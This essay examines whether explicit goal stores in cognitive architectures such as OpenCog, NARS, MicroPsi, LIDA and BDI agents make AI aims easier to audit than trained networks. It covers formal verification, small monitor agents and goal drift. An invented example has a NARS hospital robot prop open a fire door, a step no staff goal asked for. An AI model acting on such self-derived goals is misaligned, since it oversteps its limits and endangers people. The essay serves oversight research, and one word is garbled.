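# Do explicit goals make cognitive architectures easier to inspect than learned systems?

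## What a written goal is in OpenCog, NARS, LIDA and MicroPsi

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, processes and control meant to let one agent perceive, remember, reason and choose what to do. Some researchers have long hoped that a good enough design would lead to machines with general intelligence. Most AI in use today consists instead of learned systems, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training and much less from parts designed by hand.

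Anyone responsible for an agent would like to know its goals before it acts, because actions that reveal a harmful goal may already have done damage. Several cognitive architectures seem to make this possible. Unlike a trained network, each stores goals, desires or drives as separate items in memory, with a name and a few numbers attached, and uses them to select actions. In principle, an overseer could read these items and change any that looked wrong.

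How much that advantage matters depends first on what the memory holds. OpenCog, MicroPsi, NARS and LIDA, four architectures that come up often in this debate, hold rather different things in memory.

### Explicit and implicit goals

An explicit goal is an item in memory that represents something to bring about, and the system's own processes read and use it. An implicit goal is one that an observer would attribute to a system based on its behavior, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it.

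*Goals and Meta-Goals* (Goertzel, 2010) illustrates the difference between explicit and implicit goals with Webmind, the first start-up of Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind OpenCog. During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, his explicit goals for the company were to make a lot of money and to get advanced AI built, with roughly equal weight on each. Looking back, he судged that his actions fitted a split of perhaps 70% AI and 30% money. He would have sincerely reported the even split at the time, and anyone who relied on that report would have predicted the wrong decisions. The essay uses the term "well-aligned goal system" for one whose explicit goals fairly accurately reflect its implicit ones. Goertzel thinks that achieving this generally takes long practice and deep self-understanding.

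An observer can describe any series of actions as an attempt to maximize something, so showing that an implicit goal fits a system's behaviour means little. Goertzel therefore asks whether the goal is a simple and natural way to describe what the system does, and two sensible observers could disagree about that.

Work on NARS makes a similar distinction but relates the two kinds of goal differently. *A General Theory of Intelligence* uses "goal" loosely to mean a regularity inside a system that describes a stable state or a direction of development, and technically to mean a statement that the system attempts to realize. The technical sense is a special case of the loose one. On Goertzel's account, by contrast, the two kinds of goal can diverge, as they did at Webmind, and an overseer has to worry about that possibility.

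The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is the plainest example of explicit goals in software. It stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately, along with a library of plans. An intention is a desire the agent has committed to acting on. In one notation, a goal has three parts: a condition to achieve, a set of plans that might achieve it, and a condition under which the agent gives up. A robot cat looking for food would have the condition "at the food", plans for finding food, and "there is no food" as the reason to stop. If the cat completes a plan but someone has taken the food from the table it reaches, the goal remains because its condition has not been met.

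A BDI agent is not much harder to read than a to-do list. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) credits the BDI design with a clean vocabulary but objects that it doesn't explain where desires come from or how their strength changes. OpenCog, MicroPsi, NARS and LIDA each try to explain this, and the extra machinery makes their stored items less like entries in a to-do list.

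### OpenCog: goals as entries in a shared store

OpenCog is an open-source software framework for building general AI, and CogPrime is Goertzel's design for a mind that would run on it. Its central component is the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links, both called "Atoms", that several processes read and write at once. *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) gives the example of recording that cats eat mice with a link that joins a node for the predicate "eat" to an ordered list of the nodes for "cat" and "mouse". Links can point to other links, so statements can nest inside statements.

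Atoms carry two sorts of numbers, truth values and attention values. In its simplest form, a truth value gives a probability and the weight of evidence behind it. An attention value estimates the Atom's short-term and long-term importance to the system.

CogPrime represents goals as declarative statements rather than embedding them in procedures. Each goal is an atom, an entry like the others, that any process can look up. For a robot in a preschool, Goertzel suggests the everyday top-level goals of pleasing its teacher, learning new facts and skills, and keeping its body from harm. Entries of the form "Context & Procedure → Goal" connect goals to action by recording that running a given procedure in a given situation tends to achieve a given goal. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the system uses these triads to select procedures probabilistically, and the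 short-term importance of each goal atom determines which goal it works on at a given moment. The human creators supply the initial drives behind the top-level goals, though the same work says that the system may eventually be able to modify those drives itself, and arguably should be.

A person who opened the Atomspace would find the top-level goals in something close to English, because a person wrote them. But most Atoms have no English label, Goertzel notes, and most concept nodes would look to a person like groups of links that lead to more groups of links. The design also stores each concept in two forms. A small "key" holds the crisp relations and best examples, and a much larger "map" spreads the concept over many weak associations. A reader could easily find the phrase "please the teacher", but what the robot will treat as a pleased teacher depends on a key and a map that nobody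 wrote.

Programmers have implemented only part of CogPrime. Versions of it have controlled pets in virtual worlds, including one that could imitate, learn from reward and answer simple questions about its surroundings. Versions have also drawn new conclusions from relations extracted from text. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor written mostly from scratch around the same kind of store. Its designers intend it to pursue both goals that it represents explicitly and goals that arise implicitly from its self-organizing dynamics, so they do not expect the written list to be complete.

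### MicroPsi: built-in needs, learned goals

MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's architecture, bases motivation on needs, following the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory. A need, or drive, is a quantity the agent must keep near a target level, and its urge is a signal that grows as the quantity moves away from that level.

The designer fixes a short list of needs in advance. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach sorts them into physiological needs (food, water, freedom from injury), social needs (affiliation with others, and conformity to norms the agent has internalized) and cognitive needs (competence, reduction of uncertainty, and aesthetics, which directs the agent towards order and better representations). The list does not include survival, which Bach treats as an abstract concept that the physiological needs provide for.

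Each need has a target value, a current value, a weight that sets its importance relative to the others, a gain and a loss that scale the effect of good and bad events, and a decay rate at which it drifts away from target on its own. The strength of the urge is then a weighted distance:

urge = weight × |target − current level|

Suppose food and affiliation both have a target of 1. Food is at 0.4 with a weight of 2, and affiliation is at 0.2 with a weight of 1. Multiplying each gap by its weight gives an urge of 1.2 for food and 0.8 for affiliation, so the urge for food is stronger even though affiliation is further below its target. Because the levels decay, no need stays satisfied for long.

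OpenCog borrowed this scheme under the name OpenPsi, and Mikeda and Goertzel adapt it to agents that act mainly by talking. Their needs include competence, affiliation, legitimacy and nurturing, and the agent's task is to hold each within an acceptable band, with no attempt to maximize any of them. They also pass the gap through a curve before applying the weight:

urgeᵢ = ωᵢ · φᵢ(targetᵢ − levelᵢ)

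Here ωᵢ is the weight and φᵢ is a nonlinear function, for instance an S-shaped one, under which a small gap may produce almost no urge while a large one produces a sharply rising urge. Anyone reading the levels would also need to know the shape of the curve, since two similar gaps can produce urges of very different strength.

MicroPsi starts with these needs and learns its goals, meaning the situations it tries to bring about. The system generates a pleasure signal when a need moves towards its target and a displeasure signal when it moves away, and these signals create associations between the urge and the situations in which they occurred. A situation that has satisfied an urge becomes a goal, and one that has frustrated it becomes something to avoid. An observer inspecting a running agent would therefore see the named level of each need, which is easy to read, and a growing set of links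 from urges to particular situations. These links depend on the agent's history, so two agents with identical needs could look for food in different places.

The numbers on the panel give some indication of how an agent will behave. Bach argues that an agent with high loss and decay on competence and certainty will have to replenish both constantly and will overreact to failure, which roughly matches neuroticism in psychology. High decay on affiliation makes an agent extraverted, because it has to keep seeking company. Bach based these predictions on the design, at a time when the model ran only in simple simulations with several agents. Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate their own version with two agents, a contemplative dialogue partner and a research assistant, which share one architecture but differ in need weights, starting goals and available actions.

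### NARS: a sentence with a desire value

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which Pei Wang of Temple University designed, is a reasoner for conditions in which knowledge and computing time always fall short. It holds nothing as permanently true. Its language, Narsese, marks the role of each sentence by punctuation: in the summary given in *DriftScript* (2026), a work on a programming language for such systems, a full stop marks a belief, a question mark a question and an exclamation mark a goal. A goal that the door be open looks like this:

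{door} → [open]! ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩

The two numbers are the desire value, and their meaning comes from the way NARS treats evidence. For any statement, let w⁺ be the amount of evidence in favour and w the total amount. As Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, sets out, frequency and confidence are

f = w⁺ / w  and  c = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency gives the favourable share of the evidence. Confidence rises with the amount of evidence and never quite reaches 1. In practice the system receives these values with its input or computes them by inference, without counting cases one by one, and the count serves to define the unit, much as a physical standard defines a unit of length.

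In NARS, the desire value of an event S is the truth value of the statement "S implies D", where D is the system's overall desired state. Wanting S therefore means believing, to some degree, that S leads to D. *Goal and Operation*, a set of lecture notes from Temple University, notes that the system can therefore process desire values in the same way as truth values.

Xu describes D as "virtual": designers use it to define what a goal is, and it summarizes the system's current goals, but no statement in memory corresponds to it. An overseer can therefore read only the individual goal sentences and cannot look up D to check them against it.

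To decide whether to act, NARS reduces the two numbers to one, the expectation:

d = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

The system pursues the event when d exceeds a threshold set by the designer. A higher threshold makes the system more cautious. With no evidence, c is 0 and d is 0.5, which represents indifference. One favourable piece of evidence gives f = 1 and c = 0.5, so d = 0.75. Nine favourable pieces give c = 0.9 and d = 0.95. If three of the nine count against the event, d falls to 0.65. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would act only in the case of nine favourable pieces. Once a goal passes the threshold, NARS checks whether the event already holds. If it does not, NARS carries out the goal directly if it is an operation the system can perform. Otherwise, it derives further goals from its beliefs about what leads to the event.

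The notation is less transparent when the goal is to avoid something. NARS programmers have usually written "avoid G" as the goal "not G!", and Xu shows that this conflates avoiding G with pursuing its absence. Suppose a system has learned that pressing a button usually leads to no pain (frequency 0.9), but that pressing it while a light is on often leads to pain (0.7). If its goal is "not hurt!", the system derives the goal "press!" because pressing usually leads to no pain, even though nothing threatened it. Because 0.9 exceeds 0.7, it may keep pressing when the light comes on. Xu proposes a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, with an aversion value that measures how far an event implies the opposite of D.

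A new NARS instance starts with no goals; users enter the first ones, and inference adds the rest. NARS has perhaps the most varied record of small working applications among the architectures considered here. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses OpenNARS for Applications, a version built for efficient real-time use, to check that symbolic translations of reasoning problems run as intended. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) describes a NARS that receives the type, location, speed and direction of vehicles, predicts risks and recommends ways to reduce them. In NARS demonstrations, simulated agents have jumped over obstacles on the way to a finish line and braked for a pedestrian despite a standing goal to drive forward.

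### LIDA: feelings attached to content

Of the four architectures, LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, least fits the idea of a readable goal store. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) state in *LIDA* that the model has no built-in drives or specific motivators and uses feelings instead.

In LIDA, a feeling, such as distress at lacking air or relief at taking a breath, is a node in perceptual memory. Each node has a fixed sign, positive or negative, and its current activation measures how strong the feeling is. An emotion is a feeling with content. For example, in the fear of an approaching truck, a link joins the fear node to the structure that represents the truck.

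These nodes influence behaviour through a cycle that LIDA repeats several times a second. The system assembles a model of its current situation, and pieces of that model then compete for attention. A piece with strong feelings attached is more likely to win. The system broadcasts the winner to its other memories. One of these memories holds schemes, which are templates that each pair a context and an action with an expected result. If a feeling in the broadcast also appears in a scheme's context, the scheme gains activation and the system becomes more likely to select its action. In this way, thirst can make drinking more likely without any entry that reads "goal: drink".

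Someone who paused LIDA mid-run would see which feelings were active, how strong they were, and what they were attached to, along with a library of schemes. To identify the agent's goal, the observer would have to combine evidence such as strong thirst, a glass in view, and a scheme that results in drinking. Descriptions of the model mention goal representations, which pass activation to whatever is relevant to them, but there is no master list of goals.

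In 2014 LIDA's account of feelings had not yet been implemented. The working part of LIDA had been used in four software agents that reproduced results from experiments on people, including studies of attention. Its predecessor, IDA, which lacked LIDA's learning, found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty and corresponded with people by email. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) presented a fuller motivation system based on feelings, ranging from quick alarms to deliberation and planning.

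### Four tests for "inspectable"

A trained neural network contains nothing that corresponds to a goal atom, a need level, a sentence with an exclamation mark or even a feeling node. It contains a very large number of weights, none of them labelled as a goal. Its developers wrote down a training objective, but that objective belongs to the training program, and the finished network does not ordinarily use it when producing output. Mikeda and Goertzel observe that most conversational agents built on language models have no explicit motivational architecture, and that any motivation is implicit in the prompt or in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its use. An overseer has to work from these implicit goals or from interpretability research, which tries to determine what a network represents from its internal activity.

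"Inspectable" covers at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others, so it would be hasty to conclude that the architectures are inspectable and the network is not.

People have to be able to read the goal correctly, which means understanding what it does in the system. A programmer who takes "not hurt!" to mean "stay away from pain" has misunderstood the goal, even after reading every symbol.

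To make an architecture easier to inspect, its written goals also have to account for its behaviour. Webmind's stated aims were clear, but they were a poor guide to what Goertzel did. An architecture's written goals could also be a poor guide if most of its behaviour came from something else.

As a system learns, its goal list may become much harder to read than it was when the designer wrote it, perhaps within a year. MicroPsi starts with needs that stay fixed while the learned links around them multiply, whereas a NARS starts empty, so everything in it that can be read was added after it was switched on.

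Finally, an overseer who changes a goal should get the expected effect. Lowering the weight on affiliation in MicroPsi lowers that urge by simple arithmetic, but the agent may still seek company if it has learned that company also brings food. Correcting a system also doesn't strictly require reading its goals, since developers can retrain a network to change what it does without finding a goal inside it.

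## The case that written goals let people audit an agent

Auditing an agent means working out from its stored contents what it is trying to do and why it acted as it did. Supporters of cognitive architectures think written goals make this feasible. Some of their arguments are based on little more than a design sketch. The best evidence comes from BDI agents, which are simpler than OpenCog or NARS and which engineers have checked with mathematical proofs.

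### Why anyone would want to read an AI's aims

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that it doesn't give the algorithm any information about applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten applicants whom human judges rated as equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

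If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why it made a decision may be nearly impossible, but if it is a decision tree (a branching series of questions), an auditor might discover that it uses the past addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that AI algorithms should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful.

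This is a thought experiment, and it compares one kind of machine learning with another. A decision tree learns its branches from data, much as a network learns its weights, and neither contains a written goal. An auditor can see from the tree that old addresses matter, but has to know that they correlate with race.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that people would have to verify what a general AI was trying to do, because it would act in situations that nobody had listed in advance and people could not test its behaviour in all of them. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its individual moves, and if they could have, it would have played no better than they did. They could still be confident that its moves would tend towards winning positions, because they knew what its search was for. Similarly, inspecting a general AI's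 design might confirm that it was looking for solutions people would call ethical, even though they could not tell which solution it would find.

That is a good reason to want access to an AI's aims, but it doesn't settle whether the access should come from a goal store or from some way of studying a network.

### Top goals and subgoals

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubt that anyone can guarantee that an AI much more intelligent than people will be "Friendly", by which they mean that it acts for human benefit. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, they look for ways to improve the odds and recommend a particular kind of goal system.

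In the design they favour, people give the system one or more top goals, and the system derives subgoals itself, perhaps with guidance from teachers or programmers. Explicit pursuit of these goals should govern a "significant percentage" of what it does, though they don't specify the percentage or require it to be 100. OpenCog mixes goal-directed activity with spontaneous activity, and they think a stricter rule might be too demanding when it is unclear how to reach a goal. The system could still check whether its spontaneous behaviour was likely to harm its goals.

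Goertzel and Pitt consider the objection that an agent should copy human motivation instead, since the human brain is at least known to support moderately ethical behaviour. They reply that "goal" is only a convenient description when applied to people, who drop goals, pursue conflicting ones, and sometimes misjudge which goal they are pursuing, as Goertzel did at Webmind. People also have well-documented ethical failings, especially when they hold power without oversight, and nobody knows how a humanlike mind would change if it became much more intelligent.

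In their other reply, Goertzel and Pitt trace human empathy to bodily things like an infant's physical contact with its parents and the ability to fall into step with other people's breathing. A human-like mind in a metal robot or a chat window would have none of this, so it would already be an artificial mind with no long record of good behaviour to rely on. Unless designers simulate an entire person, they can only choose among non-human designs, and Goertzel and Pitt prefer one in which "goal" has a precise meaning.

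They caution that an explicit goal system does not guarantee that the AI will pursue its written goals, because other processes may intervene and even push it in the opposite direction. They claim only that such a system is a better framework than close imitation of the brain.

Goertzel and Pitt favour explicit goals because they expect better behaviour from them, and they don't describe anyone reading the list of goals. The case for auditing adds that if a precisely stated goal plays a central part in what a system does, a person who reads the goal learns something about what the system will do. I think this step is reasonable, but it depends on what percentage of the system's activity the goal governs, which Goertzel and Pitt leave open. An auditor who found "please the teacher" as an OpenCog agent's top goal would want to know whether it governed nine-tenths of the agent's activity or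 a third.

One of their suggestions could make an overseer's work harder. To keep top goals stable, they propose embedding each in a network of related concepts. If the network describes the goal well enough, it may keep influencing the system in much the same way after someone removes the goal. This is useful for preserving a good goal, but it would also make a bad goal's influence harder to remove.

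Goertzel and Pitt call their recommendation tentative, and they had no experiment comparing the two kinds of goal system. The team had not chosen the needs of its virtual-world agents with Friendliness in mind and was mainly studying how those needs interacted.

### Documented designs and short lists of values

Bickley and Torgler (2022), economists interested in who should answer for an AI's mistakes, argue in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics* that written goals let people audit an agent. Designers of a cognitive architecture have to decide which mental functions it needs and how those functions fit together. If the designers write down the goals and assumptions at each level, an investigator can check the system against them.

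The layers should also help locate a fault. Suppose an AI is treating a minority unfairly. An engineer could find the component responsible and then examine its algorithm, while a member of the public might need only a general account of how inputs led to the result. Bickley and Torgler suggest stating goals and values in event calculus, a logic for recording which events make facts start or stop being true. A program could then link each goal to the relevant actions and outcomes in terms that people can follow.

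They built and tested no such system, so all of this is untested argument. Much of it also concerns design records, and a team training a neural network can keep good records of its aims and the risks it considered. They also suggest finding out how small changes to the input would alter a decision, but an investigator can do that with either kind of system without looking inside it. In a cognitive architecture, however, some of the documented goals also exist inside the running program, where the investigator can compare them with the document.

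Hu (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, takes this idea about as far as it can go. In Hu's architecture, all values come from a small, fixed set of "Initial Weights" for basic concerns such as survival, knowledge and the avoidance of harm. The system scores each possible action by multiplying its benefit by its probability, and it can break every score down into the basic concerns:

weight of an action = sum of (Initial Weight × relevance)

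Relevance measures how strongly the action bears on each concern. Hu wants the list to be as short as possible, every entry to have an ethical justification, and the public to have a say in the final choice.

Hu tried a preliminary version on two invented scenarios. In the first, a hungry scholar escaping a fire can carry either scientific notes that civilization needs or canned food. The program scored the notes 20.80 and the food 0.80, and showed the reasoning paths behind each total, including the greater risk of death that counted against the notes. In the second, a crew meets alien life. The program rated its similarity to life on Earth at only 0.106 and recommended monitoring it remotely.

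The program can evidently show its arithmetic, which most AI systems cannot do. But Hu built both the scenarios and the values, so the scores are weak evidence of how the design would handle a problem Hu had not prepared. Hu says the work "remains at a conceptual stage".

Auditing only the Initial Weights is not enough, because the relevances matter just as much. Suppose knowledge has a weight of 10 and survival a weight of 20. Carrying the notes has a relevance of 0.9 to knowledge and −0.2 to survival, so it scores 9 − 4 = 5. Carrying the food has a relevance of 0.2 to survival and scores 4, so the scholar takes the notes. If experience then raises the food's relevance to 0.5, carrying it scores 10 and the scholar takes the food instead, although the weights haven't changed. In Hu's design, success does raise relevances over time. An auditor would therefore have to read the relevances too,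 and there are far more of them than weights.

### Tracing a goal back through NARS

NARS keeps a record that helps with links of this kind. Every sentence that enters the system from outside gets a serial number, and every sentence that NARS derives carries a list of the numbers it came from. These lists make a useful audit trail, although their purpose is to stop NARS from counting the same evidence twice. NARS pools the evidence in two sentences only if their lists do not overlap.

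Suppose a user gives a robot running NARS the goal that a door be open (input 1) and the belief that pushing the handle opens it (input 2). NARS derives the goal of pushing the handle and attaches the list 1, 2 to it. Someone who wonders why the robot is pushing the handle can follow the numbers back to the user's goal and the belief about the handle. If the belief is false, they know which input to correct.

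Because NARS works with limited memory, the list has a maximum length. When the system combines two sentences, it takes numbers from their lists alternately and drops whatever does not fit. With a limit of four, a goal with the list 1, 2, 3 and a belief with the list 4, 5 produce a new goal with the list 1, 4, 2, 5. Input 3 is missing, so if it was the mistaken one, an auditor can't find it from the new goal's list.

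The list also leaves out the intermediate steps and the inference rules that connect them. An implementation can print each step as it happens, but this helps a later investigation only if someone turned on logging and kept the log. By then, NARS may have deleted some of the sentences involved to make room for others. The record is therefore most complete for short derivations, which people could probably have worked out themselves.

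### Proving what an agent will choose

Derivation records help mainly after an agent has adopted a goal. Engineers can also check an agent before it runs, using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, explain how to do this for a robot or vehicle whose high-level decisions come from a BDI agent. Conventional control software handles the continuous work, such as keeping an aircraft on course, and the agent steps in when there is a real choice to make, for instance after a fault. The agent reasons about yes-or-no beliefs, such as the belief that some threshold has been reached, which other software derives from raw sensor readings. This leaves the agent with a limited number of distinct situations to deal with.

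A program called a model checker, in this case AJPF, then explores every possible run of the agent's actual code. Wherever a belief might or might not arrive from outside, the checker follows both possibilities. It tests each run against the required property, and if a run fails, it returns that run as a counterexample.

Dennis gives a small example with two rules: if you believe there is an obstacle, stop; if you believe there is a path, follow it. The agent can believe there is an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so the checker has four cases to try. It has to prove that the agent will try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The interesting case is when the agent believes there are both, because both rules apply.

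Separate stores of beliefs and goals are what make such properties possible to state. The checker can look up whether the agent currently believes something, has it as a goal or intends it. Fisher and colleagues can therefore write a very general safety requirement:

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ

Here B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends" and ◇ means "at some future time". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

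A proof of this kind covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs, but not what then happens in the world. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit because nobody has a perfect model of the world. They also think it matches how we judge people, since we generally think someone acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see.

They proved, for example, that when a search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty, but the robot could still miss someone buried under rubble. They could not prove that a satellite would always stay on its path, but they could prove that if it noticed it had left the path, it would intend to return. One failed proof was also useful because it exposed a bug in which a badly timed message could make the satellite try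 to move to two places at once.

### A worked case: joining a platoon

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. For *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (2017), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues wrote a BDI agent to make the decisions in each following vehicle. They verified the same code they ran in a driving simulator and on outdoor rovers.

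A vehicle that wants to join first asks the leader. If it is to join in the middle, the leader tells another vehicle to open a gap, and it sends its agreement once the gap is there. The joining vehicle then changes lane, closes up on the vehicle in front and finally switches to automatic steering. Changing lane too early could cause a crash, so one property they wanted was:

□(G join → (¬D change lane W B agreement))

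The new symbols are □ for "always", G for "has the goal", D for "does" and W for "unless". In words, a vehicle that has the goal of joining never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. They proved this for the case in which the agreement never arrives, so the vehicle never starts to change lane.

The agent had 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions and messages. Its possible runs contained 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions between them. Verifying it took about 20 minutes in the team's set-up, though they also mention 12 hours for some properties. These numbers are small for software, but the verification covered everything the agent could do under the team's assumptions, which ordinary testing would not have guaranteed.

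The check relied on assumptions, however. Checking every possible combination of beliefs and messages would have been infeasible, so Kamali and colleagues modelled how the vehicle and the communications would realistically behave, and assumed that communication was reliable. In their first model of the vehicle, every lane change the agent requested succeeded, so verification could not reveal that the agent had no plan for a failed one. The team found the omission only in simulation.

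AJPF was also too slow to check several agents together. To check the whole platoon, the team used a different checker on a simplified model of a leader and three followers that left out the agents' beliefs and intentions. Each property took less than three seconds to check, but the team could no longer check what an agent believed or intended. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) describes the same rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a general obstacle to model checking groups of agents.

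Engineers still choose BDI agents for this reason. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) cites the advantage of checking the code that will actually run, and doing so in advance so that the checks don't slow the agent down in operation. It also suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language so that people with no training in logic could judge whether they were the right ones to prove.

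In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used a BDI agent as a safety monitor for a robot designed to inspect nuclear sites. The agent has a single plan. If it believes an obstacle is too close, meaning within 5 centimetres, it sends a stop command and records the belief that the robot has stopped. They proved that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. This result needs careful reading, because the plan adds that belief straight after sending the command, so the agent would hold it even if the wheels were still turning. The proof also sets no deadline for stopping, because the model checker, AJPF, cannot handle explicit timing.

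Besides this proof, Benjumea and colleagues separately verified a model of the software that passes on movement commands, showing that a request to stop replaces every such command with one for zero speed. They also moved obstacles into the robot's way in the laboratory, and it stopped each time. They note that stopping is not always safe, since the robot may come to rest beside a hazard.

### What the case needs to be true

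Written goals plausibly explain much of what a BDI agent does, because people wrote its plans. This is much less certain for OpenCog, because some of its activity is spontaneous, and Wang denies that the goals in NARS determine its behaviour at all. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people read such goals correctly.

The agent's beliefs also have to be accurate, which Fisher and colleagues treat as a separate problem for other methods to solve. An agent that never knowingly chooses a dangerous action can still do a lot of harm if it is badly informed, and an auditor who looked only at its goals would find nothing wrong.

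A check also remains valid only if the program stays much as it was when someone checked it. I think this is the most serious gap between the evidence and the claim. Kamali and colleagues assumed a fixed library of plans and noted that the basic BDI design has no built-in way to learn. Fisher and colleagues had not considered planning or learning in any detail. OpenCog, NARS, LIDA and MicroPsi are all meant to learn constantly, so a proof about one of them might soon stop applying. Repeating the check would be slow even for an agent with 12 goals, and the number of ways a BDI agent can behave grows very quickly as it gains plans.

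Finally, the readable system has to be good enough to use. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, noted that the most powerful methods were often among the least transparent. Neural networks have become far more capable since then, and cognitive architectures have not kept up. One possible compromise, as in Safe-ROS, is to have a small verified agent monitor a more capable, unverified system. This can work well when the danger is as easy to specify as an obstacle 5 centimetres away. But people can then read only the monitor's goal, and they still need another way to learn what the more capable system is trying to do.

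## The case that written goals do not fix behaviour

Pei Wang designed a system that stores its goals as short, punctuated sentences, but he doubts that choosing those sentences carefully can make an AI safe. He argues that the goals people give a system are only one influence on what it does, and not always the main one. He doesn't deny that people can read the goals.

Wang made this case most directly in April 2012, in an exchange of messages with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser 2012), Muehlhauser proposed that researchers speed up work on AI safety and slow down work on AI capabilities, so that the first AI to surpass people would be safe. Wang disagreed, largely because he didn't believe a designer could settle in advance what an intelligent machine would want.

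### Wang's argument

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and computing resources fall short. He told Muehlhauser that the goals of any system with this ability change with its experience. The goals it derives from its initial goals "are not necessarily their logical implications", because the derivation also depends on its beliefs, which come from its experience. Designers could fully control the goals only by controlling the system's whole experience, which Wang considers practically impossible.

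Wang then supposed that the goals never changed. The system's behaviour would still depend on its knowledge and on how much time and memory it had, and it could do damage because it was ignorant about a new situation. Designers might guarantee safety by fixing the knowledge and resources too, but in his view they would then have built an ordinary computer program. The verified BDI agents that steer platoon vehicles come close to this, since the proofs about them hold only while their plans stay the same.

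Wang therefore expects safety to come mainly from education, meaning control over what a system experiences, especially early on. He compares demanding a safe design to demanding that parents have only babies who will never become criminals. Researchers would have to learn how to teach these systems by working with "baby AGIs", and even good teaching would not guarantee safety. One reader commented under the dialogue that people are terrible at educating children, and that this sounds like a reason not to build such a machine. That is a fair reply to Wang's views on research policy, but it does not address his claim about goals.

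### How NARS gets from one goal to another

NARS has exact rules for deriving goals, so it is possible to check how far its behaviour can move away from what people wrote.

NARS derives new goals by reasoning backwards from existing ones. If a result usually follows from some condition, then a goal of reaching the result is a reason to bring about the condition. NARS derives goal A from goal G and a belief only if that belief, together with A having happened, would let it conclude that G would happen.

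The new goal needs a desire value, which measures how far it leads to the system's overall desired state, D. If A leads to G and G leads to D, then A leads to D, so NARS can treat the step as an ordinary deduction. Xu argues on these grounds that goal derivation should use the standard deduction function. If the belief has frequency f₁ and confidence c₁, and the goal has f₂ and c₂, the derived goal has

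f = f₁ × f₂  and  c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂.

NARS does not act on a derived goal straight away, because the action might ruin something more important. It first merges the new desire value with any it already holds for the same event, in a record called the event's desire table. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, gives the rule for merging, which he calls revision. With the constant k set to 1, each confidence converts into an amount of evidence:

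w = c / (1 − c)

NARS adds the two amounts of evidence and converts the total, w, back to a confidence, c, with c = w / (w + 1). The merged frequency is the average of the two frequencies, weighted by the amount of evidence behind each.

As with beliefs, the lists of input numbers must not overlap, so two derivations that share an input belief don't count as independent, even if they start from different goals.

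Once the merged desire value passes the threshold, NARS pursues the event, which can then produce further goals.

### An illustrative example: the fire door

In this invented example, a hospital delivery robot runs on NARS, and the staff have given it three goals: medicines reach the wards on time, meals arrive hot, and the battery lasts the whole shift. Each goal has a desire value of (1.0, 0.9). The robot has learned from separate experiences that propping open a certain fire door helps with each goal. Each of these three beliefs has a truth value of (0.9, 0.9), which corresponds to nine pieces of evidence, about eight of them favourable. The threshold for action is 0.85.

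Suppose the robot works on the medicines first. It derives the goal of propping open the door, with a frequency of 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 and a confidence of 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The expectation is 0.729 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.5, or about 0.79. This is below the threshold, so the robot leaves the door alone.

It later works on the meals and then on the battery, deriving the same goal with the same numbers each time. Each derivation adds 0.729 / 0.271 = 2.69 units of evidence.

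| Derivations merged | Total evidence | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 0.729 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 5.38 | 0.843 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 8.07 | 0.890 | 0.86 |

After the third derivation, the robot props the door open. No single goal from the staff would have led it to do this. More derivations of the same kind would raise the expectation towards 0.9 but never past it, because the frequency stays at 0.9, so a robot with a threshold of 0.9 would never act on them.

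The outcome also depends on details of the software that no goal mentions. According to Xu, some earlier NARS practice calculated the confidence of a derived goal as c₁ × c₂ alone. That would give 0.81 here, and the robot would act after the second derivation. The decision rule in Wang's 2010 specification works in the other direction, because it also considers how plausible it is that the system can achieve the goal:

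plausibility × (desirability − 0.5) + 0.5 > threshold

With a plausibility of 0.9, the third derivation scores only 0.82, and the door stays shut.

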